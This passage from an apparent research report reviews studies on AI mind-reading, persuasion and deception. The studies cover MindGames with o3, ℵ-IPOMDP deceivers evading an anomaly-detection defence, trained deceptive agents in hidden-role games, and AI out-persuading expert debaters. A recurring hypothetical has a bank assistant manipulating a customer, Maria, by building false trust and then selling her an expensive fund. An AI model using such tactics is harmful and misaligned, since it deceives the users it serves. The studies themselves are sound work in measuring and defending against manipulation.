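The gap between people and the standard model is small. It comes to four more correct guesses in every hundred conversations. If the fact had two equally likely answers, flipping a coin would score 50%, so the people barely beat the coin and the model beat it by only a little more. On the same assumption, and if each guesser was equally accurate for both answers, the likelihood ratio shows how much a guess is worth as evidence, as it did for Maria's sense of being convinced:

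- people: 0.53 / 0.47 = 1.13
- best standard model: 0.57 / 0.43 = 1.33
- specially trained model: 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85

A guess with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence. A bank that wanted to know whether Maria had money she wasn't mentioning would therefore learn very little from a guess with a ratio of 1.13, and not much more from one with a ratio of 1.33.

A four-point gap could be luck, depending on how many conversations each guesser judged. If people and the model were equally good and had judged 1,000 conversations each, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, compared with less than 1% if they had judged 2,500 each. Picking the best of several models after seeing the results also makes the winner look slightly better than it is.

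The specially trained model matters more for the premise. Its 21-point lead over people is large, and it suggests that conversations contain clues that both people and standard models miss. Tests of standard models can therefore understate how well a system could read people if a company built it for that purpose. A comparison with people who question others for a living would be useful, though research on lie detection gives little reason to expect that they would close the gap.

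Small differences in accuracy also add up over many conversations. Across a million conversations, guessing right 57% of the time instead of 53% gives 40,000 more correct guesses. That might help a swindler who needs only a few good targets, but it would not help a system that had to be right about one gatekeeper, because it would still be wrong 43% of the time.

AISI has also studied whether AI can get people to reveal secrets, which is a different skill from guessing them. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen (2025) described games with 16,000 people who had an incentive not to share information if the other player was an AI. Gausen called AI "superhuman" at extracting secrets in these games, but gave no figure for the size of its lead. Reading people may be only part of the explanation, because a player who mistakes the AI for a person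 has less reason to keep quiet. A system could therefore win by passing as human and asking for the secret.

How much people tell a chatbot about themselves depends a good deal on its instructions. According to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), people revealed up to 12.5 times more personal information to chatbots that researchers had built to extract it. A chatbot doesn't need to infer where someone lives or what they earn if they have already told it.

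### MindGames

The most direct experiments on planning use a game called MindGames, in which one player has to change another's choice by telling them true facts. Moore, Cooper and colleagues designed it to measure what they call planning theory of mind (*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, 2026). This is the ability to learn about someone's mental states through conversation and use a causal model of those states to plan how to change them. Ordinary persuasion experiments cannot isolate this ability, because a persuader can also succeed with stock arguments that would work on almost anybody.

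A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. In one scenario, these are policies on language models, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety and control of the models, the speed of development, and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, three for each proposal, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to safety and control, speed, and trust, and prefers the proposal with the best total across the three.

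In the example that Moore and colleagues give, the persuader wants A and the target starts out preferring C. The target does not know that A speeds up development, which it would like, or that C reduces safety and control, which it would not. Nor does it know that B would raise both development speed and public trust, and it likes both. Suppose each effect that the target likes counts as +1 and each that it dislikes as −1. These scores fit the example:

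| What the target knows | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (a tie, so it doesn't move) |
| Also that C reduces safety and control | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two. Praising A is not enough, and telling the target everything leads it to choose B. To pick the right two facts, the persuader needs to know what the target likes and what it has already heard.

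In what Moore and colleagues call the "revealed" condition, a panel shows the persuader all of this. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has no panel and has to ask.

Luck does not get a persuader far. Suppose it reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating itself. Each time, it has a 7/9 chance of avoiding the two facts that would ruin its case. If it avoids them throughout, it has been drawing from the other seven facts, and it still needs both of the useful ones to come up. Its chance of winning is therefore

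P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is the chance of missing neither useful fact. It equals 1 minus the chances of missing each fact, plus the chance of missing both, which the subtraction counted twice. P is highest at n = 6, where it is only about 7.5%.

In the first experiment, the target was a "rational bot", a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, believed every fact it heard and always chose the proposal with the best total. Rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. They played about 200 games in each condition. When the bot's mind was hidden, people won 29% of their games and o3 won 6%. When it was revealed, people won 22% and o3 won 65%.

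The conversation records suggest that o3 lost because it made little use of the answers to its questions. In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game about what the bot knew or wanted and revealed 2.5 facts, close to the two they needed. o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. By the formula above, a persuader that revealed five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, which is roughly how often o3 won.

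People weren't very good at the game either. They won 29% of the time on average, though some never won and some won every time. Oddly, they did no better when they could see everything about the target. In that condition the task is mostly arithmetic, and o3 was far better at it.

### When the target is a person

The second experiment replaced the bot with people, who played a role. Moore and colleagues told them which things to like and dislike, and offered them a dollar for each game in which they picked the best proposal by those values. In the third experiment, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey beforehand. The persuader could now also try to change what the target cared about. These were the rates at which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal:

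| Target | People, mind hidden | o3, mind hidden | People, mind revealed | o3, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

With minds hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment. It is safe to conclude that o3 went from clearly worse than people against the bot to at least roughly level with them against human targets. With minds revealed, its lead was significant in both experiments. The samples were small because many players dropped out and the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not match their own values. The 94% figure comes from 18 games, of which o3 won 17.

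o3 achieved this while asking almost nothing. In the hidden condition it asked 0.4 questions per game when the targets had assigned values, and 0.6 when they had their own. It went on revealing four or five facts per game, the approach that had failed against the bot. Moore and colleagues then worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after reading the same conversations. With assigned values and hidden minds, o3's messages would have won over the bot in 2% of games, although they won over people in 51%. Human persuaders' messages would also have won over the bot in 2% of games, and they won over people in 34%. So people, too, mostly did without the careful planning that some of them had managed against the bot.

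This doesn't mean that the human targets were foolish. In 61% of cases in the role-play experiment, they made the same choice as the bot would have. In another 20% their choice was different but just as good for them, and in the remaining 19% it was better than the bot's, judged with full information. When two proposals tied, the bot always stuck to its first preference, whereas a person might go along with the persuader if they saw no downside.

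In the example with the three proposals, moving from C to A leaves the target better off, by 1 to 0 once all the facts are in. But B would have been better still, and the persuader had a reason to hide that. Targets' bonuses averaged nine cents, so they seldom found the best proposal. By Tarsney's test, a persuader who moves the target from C to A has not manipulated it, because A is closer to what the target would choose with full information. An adviser who treated Maria this way could truthfully say that she had gained from the advice, and she might never learn that there was a better option.

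### What o3 was doing

Moore and colleagues conclude that an agent can be persuasive without planning theory of mind. They suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 relies on learned associations between situations and the moves that tend to work in them. Such associations would be enough when a panel displays the target's mental states, and would often be enough when the target is a cooperative person, but not when the persuader has to learn the target's mental states by asking. In one conversation from the third experiment, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. This looks like an attempt to change what the target valued, and it requires no special knowledge of the target.

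They acknowledge that the scores do not prove this account. o3 might instead have trouble planning over several steps, holding information in mind or keeping track of what it knows and doesn't know. Its success when minds were revealed shows that it could calculate which facts to disclose. But a persuader can win that version with a single message, so this success doesn't show that o3 could plan a whole conversation. The program that sorted the persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures could also have made mistakes.

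Another possible explanation is that the bot was an unusual conversation partner. People volunteer information in conversation. For example, Moore and colleagues quote a typical remark in which a target asks which option would do most for the environment, which tells the persuader what the target wants. Language models learn from human writing, and so mostly from conversations in which people cooperate, so they may be good at using what people volunteer and poor at dealing with someone who answers only direct questions. That would explain some of o3's large improvement with human targets, but not all of it, because if o3 had used the volunteered information to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot as well.

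These accounts lead to different predictions about later models. If o3 lacked any causal understanding of minds, better models might keep failing the hidden condition for a long time. If it was only bad at asking questions and holding back facts, some training or a better instruction might be enough. The chatbots in the King's College study got people to disclose a great deal once researchers designed them to, which favours the second account. However, collecting facts about someone is easier than using those facts to plan.

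In the 2025 MindGames study by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview showed the same pattern. It succeeded 78% of the time when the target's mind was revealed, but not significantly more than 10% of the time when it was hidden, so o3 brought no improvement when the target's mind was hidden. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. But o3 is now an old model, and a failure from April 2025 is poor evidence that AI cannot do something. The closest thing to an update comes from Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games, in which GPT-5 worked out how sophisticated its opponent was from that opponent's moves. This required inferring something about a hidden mind during an interaction, which o3 had seemed unable to do. The game is still much simpler than a conversation, since it has only three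 possible moves and nobody has to think of a question.

For now, the case for superhuman mind-reading is strongest when the AI already has information about the person. o3 was weak at eliciting what it needed to know, but many real assistants would not have to elicit it. The bank's assistant could have Maria's account history, her answers to a risk questionnaire and three years of her questions about tax. That would put it much closer to the revealed condition, in which o3 beat human persuaders against all three kinds of target. How much the extra information helped o3 is uncertain. Its rise from 51% to 66% with assigned values was not statistically significant, and its rise from 43% to 94% with people's own values is not significant if the excluded games are included. Testing whether messages tailored to a person persuade better than good general ones requires much larger experiments.

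## Why a deeper reasoner can deceive a shallower one

Suppose the bank's assistant starts by advising Maria against one of the bank's credit cards. The bank loses a little money, and Maria concludes that the assistant is impartial. A month later it recommends the expensive fund, and she buys it. To plan this, the assistant has to predict what Maria will infer from the first piece of advice, and the plan fails if she anticipates it. The argument's second premise, that modelling people better gives more power over them, is most plausible in cases like this one, where one side can simulate the other's reasoning but the other can't do the same.

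Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. Two programs, or "agents", play a repeated game, and an agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities it assigns. Its depth of mentalising is the number of levels of nested modelling it can carry out, counted from −1:

- Level −1 only reacts. It has wants, but it treats its partner as part of the environment.
- Level 0 assumes that its partner is at level −1 and infers from the partner's moves what type of partner it is.
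- Level 1 assumes that its partner is at level 0. It simulates the partner's inference, including how its own next move will change that inference.

The level-0 agent uses Bayes' rule:

P(type | all moves so far) ∝ P(latest move | type) × P(type | earlier moves)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies its old probability for each type by how likely that type was to make the latest move, given the moves before it. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

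The level-1 agent has to keep track of both what its partner wants and what its partner believes:

P(wants, new belief | all moves so far) ∝ P(partner's latest move | wants, old belief) × P(new belief | old belief, own move) × P(wants, old belief | earlier moves)

The middle factor on the right is the effect of the agent's own move on its partner's belief. This factor makes deception possible because the agent can choose a move for that effect, even if the move brings an immediate loss.

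### Twelve rounds of the ultimatum game

In each of twelve rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three types of level −1 sender. One makes all eleven offers equally often. The other two are "threshold" senders, which try to keep at least 0.1 or at least 0.5 of each unit. They usually start with a low offer, raise it after a refusal, and never offer more than the receiver has already accepted.

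A low first offer usually reveals a threshold sender, and the receiver then refuses its offers until the sender will go no higher. The receiver does best to accept every offer from a random sender, because refusing one has no effect on the next.

A level-1 sender can work all this out, so it pretends to be random. In the simulations, it opened with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, and then cut its offers sharply. The offers in this example are invented, but the senders follow the paper's rules. The receiver starts by thinking the three types are equally likely. Threshold senders choose with some noise. I assume that each extra 0.1 they would give away makes an offer about 2.7 times less likely, which matches the noise in the receiver's own choices.

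| Round | Offer | Chance of this offer from a random sender | Chance from a threshold sender | Receiver's belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | | | | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 9% | 23% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 to 12 | 0.1 each time | 9% | already ruled out | 100% |

The generous opening offer makes the receiver fairly confident that the sender is random. The second offer looks more like a threshold sender's and lowers that confidence somewhat. If the receiver accepts it, the sender then raises its offer to 0.3, and if the receiver refuses, the sender can drop to 0.1. A threshold sender would make neither move, so the receiver becomes certain that the sender is random, and no later offer can change that belief.

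A receiver that accepts all twelve offers gets 1.9 units, and the sender keeps 10.1. The receiver had expected about 0.5 units a round, or 6 in total. In Alon and colleagues' own simulations, the receiver rated "random" as the most likely type throughout the game. The sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more if it was 0.5.

The receiver can't recognize nine offers of 0.1 in a row as suspicious, because it uses Bayes' rule to compare only the sender types on its list. A random sender has about a 1 in 2.4 billion chance of making those nine offers, but it has the same chance of making any other particular sequence of nine. Once the receiver has ruled out the threshold senders, the random sender is the only type left.

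Alon and colleagues conclude that deception requires theory of mind, but this follows partly from their definition, which requires the deceiver to reason more deeply than the victim. In the ordinary sense of the word, people who reason equally deeply often deceive each other. The assistant that mentions only a fund's three good years can deceive Maria without reasoning more deeply than she does, as long as she doesn't know how it chooses what to report.

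### Why the receiver can't just think harder

To model the level-1 sender correctly, the receiver would also have to model the sender's model of the receiver. That inner receiver would have to match the real one, so it would need its own model of the sender, which would contain another receiver, and so on without end. An agent with a fixed, finite depth can't contain a complete copy of itself within one of its parts. According to Alon and colleagues, all nested frameworks of this kind have this limit.

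A receiver at level 2 could model the level-1 sender, but a level-3 sender could then deceive it. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates such a contest in an evolving society of deceivers and investigators. The investigators had to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to dominate them, which led to an arms race.

The limit is less restrictive for people than it sounds. A shallow agent can't model deeper ones in general, but it can recognise a particular trick. The receiver could add a fourth type to its list, a sender that opens high and then drops, without representing anybody's beliefs. People do much the same when they learn what a common scam looks like. Unlike the agents in the model, which stay at one depth for the whole game, people can also go a level deeper when they have a reason to, as Maria would if she asked why a bank's assistant was criticising the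 bank's credit card.

### Noticing without understanding

Alon and colleagues' own defence doesn't require the victim to reason more deeply. They compare it to ants guarding a colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards may not understand the disguise, but they can notice that the parasite eats and never works. Likewise, the receiver in the example can notice that 1.9 units is very little, since a random sender would give so little in only about one game in 22,000.

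The defence, which they call the ℵ-mechanism (after the Hebrew letter aleph), makes two checks in every round for each type on the receiver's list:

- Pattern: do the offers look like ones this type would make? The program simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, a common tool for shrinking computer files. If the real sequence is too repetitive, it shrinks more than the simulated ones and fails.
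- Reward: is the total so far within the range this type would usually give? With the setting at 0.1, for example, the total must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no types are left, it concludes that it is facing something it can't model and refuses every remaining offer. Both sides lose money this way, but the sender stands to lose more. The threat works because the sender reasons deeply enough to foresee the refusals.

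The defence made earnings more equal, but usually didn't make the receiver much richer. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Without the defence, the receiver got about 0.1 a round. Against the sender with the low threshold, the best settings raised this to about 0.2, still far below the 0.5 that a random sender gives on average. Against the sender with the high threshold, the receiver usually ended up with less than 0.1 because it started refusing early. The sender also lost heavily, so the gap shrank mainly because both earned less.

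There were also many false alarms. With the reward setting at 0.1, a genuinely random sender has a 20% chance of falling outside the range at any one check. At 0.3 the chance is 60%, and the receiver checks every round. Over a whole game, the strictest settings made a false alarm almost certain. Even with lenient settings, the receiver's average earnings from an honest random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4. (An oversensitive alarm looks a lot like paranoia, and *Between prudence and paranoia* reports that simulated agents also become paranoid when their theory of mind is too sophisticated.)

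A deeper sender can run the same checks on itself before it makes an offer. In the simulations, it varied its offers to look random and gave just enough to stay within the limits. When staying within them no longer benefited it, it let its offers trigger the alarm. A sender that perfectly imitated a random one would escape detection but gain nothing, since it would have to be just as generous. This protection disappears if one round matters far more than the others, because a deceiver can behave perfectly until that round and then betray its partner, when the partner's refusal of later offers no longer matters.

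The defence would also be harder for Maria to use, because she doesn't know what she should expect to earn. Suppose the expensive fund trails a cheap one by an average of one percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of about five points. She would need (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years of results for the average gap to be two standard errors from zero. Looking up the fee would work much better. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar check could compare a language model's output with what one would expect in that context, but it is hard to say what to expect in an open conversation.

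### How far extra depth pays

In the ultimatum game, one extra level of reasoning is enough to take most of the money, but the benefit may not grow in proportion to the number of levels. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij measured what each further order of theory of mind adds in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013). They had programs play four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Three were rock-paper-scissors and two variants of it with five moves. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids one each round. The higher bid wins.

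In rock-paper-scissors, a zero-order program predicts its opponent's next move from past moves alone. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the program plays scissors. A first-order program models what the opponent expects. If the program has mostly played scissors, it predicts that the opponent will play rock, so it plays paper. A second-order program takes into account that the opponent may be modeling the program's expectations in the same way. The level-1 sender in the ultimatum game attributes beliefs to the receiver, so it roughly corresponds to a first-order program.

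First-order programs clearly beat zero-order ones, and in rock-paper-scissors they won almost every round when both sides learned quickly. Second-order programs also beat first-order ones in most conditions, usually by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order programs had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and fourth-order programs had almost none over third-order ones. In those last matches, the faster learner usually won at rock-paper-scissors, and Limited Bidding tended to end in a draw.

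De Weerd and colleagues considered whether rock-paper-scissors is too simple, since three moves allow only three different predictions. But a game with five moves produced the same pattern. Their explanation is that a second-order program becomes hard to predict when it meets a third-order one. When its predictions fail, its confidence in them drops and it falls back on simpler play. Once the deeper program adjusts, those predictions work again and the second-order program switches back. It protects itself by dropping a model that has stopped working, much as the ℵ-mechanism does.

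People already use second-order theory of mind, so an AI would have to use the third order or higher to outthink them through depth alone, and these simulations show little gain there. On this evidence, GPT-4's good results on sixth-order questions would not be a great cause for alarm.

These games are very simple, though. The players don't talk, and both know the same things about the game. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), by the same three researchers, used a game in which two players compete to trade coloured chips with a third. Each player needs certain colours to cross a board. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, theory of mind helped little, because programs could learn from experience which offers worked. When these changed every game, it helped much more. Real conversations are closer to the changing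 version, so the 2013 study may understate the value of deeper reasoning.

Evolution doesn't seem to favour unlimited depth of reasoning either. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) simulates the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Players with limited reasoning did well under natural selection, as long as they sometimes made mistakes and the gain from waiting was tempting.

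### Depth or knowledge of the victim

The level-1 sender reasons more deeply than the receiver, but it also knows which types are on the receiver's list and how noisy the receiver's choices are. If the list didn't include a random sender, the level-1 sender couldn't pass as one and would need another disguise. Deeper reasoning helps a deceiver little if it has the wrong picture of its victim. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor wasn't a deeper reasoner than the judge, but he knew her starting belief.

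A deceiver can also use trial and error instead of deeper reasoning. An earlier version of Alon and colleagues' paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024), describes "black-box" manipulation, in which a deceiver learns by trial which inputs produce which responses, without knowing how the victim decides. This usually takes many attempts on a victim who doesn't adapt. A human salesman who tried ten approaches on Maria would annoy her before he found the best one. An assistant with a million customers could test each approach on thousands of people like Maria and use only the most successful one on her, so she would see a single attempt and have no pattern to notice.

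Several findings suggest that knowledge and practice matter more than extra depth:

- In further experiments by de Weerd and colleagues, programs playing simple games such as rock-paper-scissors gained more from remembering an opponent's past moves than from modelling its mind. In Limited Bidding, theory of mind had benefits beyond memory.
- In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models playing poker based deception on a model of their opponent only when they had a memory of earlier hands.
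- In MindGames, o3 kept up with human persuaders while asking people almost nothing.

Many ways of deceiving people need no nested reasoning. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 factors that help to deceive people. Five mainly hide the truth, six mainly create false beliefs, and ten, including urgency, push people to act without thinking. A message that an offer ends tonight can work on Maria even if its sender knows nothing about her.

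Some depth is still necessary for a disguise that relies on the victim's own inferences. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained programs with only second-order theory of mind to hide which team they were on. In their game, a red soldier hunts a general whom the blue soldiers are trying to rescue, and the blue soldiers don't know who is on their side. For each action, the program estimated the factor by which an onlooker would raise or lower its belief in the soldier's true role:

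ρ = P(action | true role) / P(action), averaged over the roles the onlooker thinks possible

The bonus for an action was −log ρ. If a red soldier would fire in a certain direction 60% of the time and the onlooker's average for all roles is 20%, then ρ = 60/20 = 3, and the soldier loses points by firing there. If the onlooker already knows the soldier is red, ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero, so pretending gains nothing. Red soldiers trained with this bonus misled other players and also did better in the game. Because they were rewarded for deceiving, the study shows only that second-order modelling was enough for this task, not that such programs would choose to deceive without the bonus.

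An AI that reasons a level or two deeper than people would probably have a modest advantage. An AI with detailed information about a person and practice on millions of others could have a much larger advantage.

### Children and other primates

The models only show what would happen if agents reasoned in certain ways, but there is some evidence that understanding minds leads to deception in people too. Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, worked with three-year-olds who at first didn't lie in a hiding game, even though lying would have won them a treat. They taught some of the children about beliefs and other mental states, and others about physical concepts. The children who learned about minds began to deceive consistently and were still doing so more than a month later. The other children lied significantly less.

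Because the researchers compared two kinds of training, this is good evidence that learning about minds caused the lying. But the children went from little or no grasp of false belief to a basic one. This is the step from zero to first order, where de Weerd and colleagues also found a large gain, so we can't infer from it what would happen well beyond the adult level. The study measured whether children lied in a game that rewarded lying, not whether their lies would have fooled a wary adult or whether they became less honest at home.

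The evidence from other primates is correlational. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) used field reports of tactical deception, such as one animal misleading another to get food. It found that species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially large in monkeys and apes, deceived more often, after adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species. The size of the rest of the brain and group size had no significant effect. This fits the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis that social intelligence evolved partly because it helped animals manipulate one another.

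A larger neocortex could help an animal deceive without giving it a theory of mind. A monkey might learn that an alarm call makes others drop their food, and call again the next time it is hungry, without any idea of what the others believe. Field reports also depend on what observers noticed and how they interpreted it, and people who study clever species may be quicker to see behavior as deceptive.

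## AI compared with expert human persuaders

In typed conversations with strangers, AI systems already change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Most of the evidence suggests that AI is more persuasive because it can tell people more in the same time, rather than because it reads them better.

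### The contest

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much further people's ratings moved than the control group's. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

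Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who could persuade better than AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them vote on which positions everyone would argue. A third group consisted of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The four best persuaders in each group, except the random laypeople, won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Effects and leads in the table are in percentage points.

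| Human persuaders | Pay, besides prizes | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople from the tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 a conversation | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 a conversation | 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
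| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 a conversation | 8 more paid hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but the gain in their effect was too small to distinguish from chance. (The leads of 4.6 and 4.1 make coaching look even less useful than it was, because they come from different calculations. The first uses AI's average over three experiments, and the second uses its result in the coaching experiment alone. Compared with AI in the debaters' own first experiment,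 the lead had been 6.0.)

No individual human clearly beat AI either. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments. The debaters held only about 20 conversations each, so the estimate pulls every person's result toward the group average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 individual results were significantly above AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if every human had been exactly as good as AI. Of the people who started out against a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

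In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give that charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21p (21.3% of the bonus) and the canvassers raised it by about 7p (6.6%). By these estimates, AI was more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

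In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their positions again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first one. The small effect of AI that remained is some evidence that people hadn't only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because they would have had little reason to keep giving a shifted answer months later.

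On this evidence, AI is superhuman in Linch's sense on at most one dimension. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, and they could not start typing until their partner had replied. A canvasser's skill may also depend partly on voice and facial expression. The experiments did not test politicians, salespeople or negotiators as a group, or any persuader whom the listener already knew and trusted.

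### Speed and volume

A persuader that understands its listeners better should keep some advantage when it has to be brief, because it would know which few things to say. One part of the second experiment comes close to testing this. The AI normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters had taken a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some copies of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). These copies had the same knowledge and the same ability to read people as before, so the AI's usual advantage must depend on how much it can write and how fast.

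Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 conditions (groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI), the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

Accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well, and listeners barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up", so it accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. This is close to the invented case in which the fact that Maria was convinced was no evidence that a claim was true.

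The 89% correlation across the 13 conditions is too strong to be due to chance. I calculate a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 97%, treating the conditions as independent. But the correlation doesn't show that making more claims caused the persuasion. Nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed, and the AI that made more claims than people also wrote more, replied faster and gave listeners less time to think of objections. A pattern across group averages can also be much weaker among the individuals in each group. Persuasion could even lead to more claims, since a listener who is warming to an argument may ask more questions, which prompt more claims in reply.

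Slowing the AI down was a proper experiment, but it changed several things at once. Listeners' ratings of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt each fell by 6 or 7 points. The models were still just as able to read people, so feeling understood seems to depend partly on how much the partner writes.

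The tie with the coached debaters doesn't fully fit the claims explanation either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made about 12, over more turns, and was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, a difference just short of significance. When they excluded the slowed-down AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive, which was also not significant. Humans may have persuaded slightly more with each claim, perhaps by picking points that suited the listener. If so, they read their listeners better than the AI did.

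More claims might persuade more for several reasons. Each claim could add a little, or a long list could look like a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that with more claims, a listener is more likely to meet the argument they are most receptive to. If that is right, making many claims is a substitute for mind-reading, because a persuader who didn't know which of 37 points mattered to Maria could make all 37 instead of only that one.

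### Tailoring the message

A more direct test of whether knowledge of the listener matters is to give it to an AI and see whether the AI becomes more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

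When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would come to agree with it more were 81.2% higher than for a human opponent without the information. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This increase means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). Human opponents who had the same information were no more persuasive than those without it.

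That comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper described this difference as significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. Their best estimate is still that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

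A far larger study found a real but small benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They told the model the listener's starting opinion and the listener's own explanation of it.
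- They trained models on earlier conversations along with such explanations and nine facts about each listener, such as age and party.
- They used a second model with all of this information to pick, from a set of possible replies, the one it predicted would persuade that listener most.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to an effect of about 9 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the three experiments. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence added much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend heavily on understanding the listener did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences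 before arguing.

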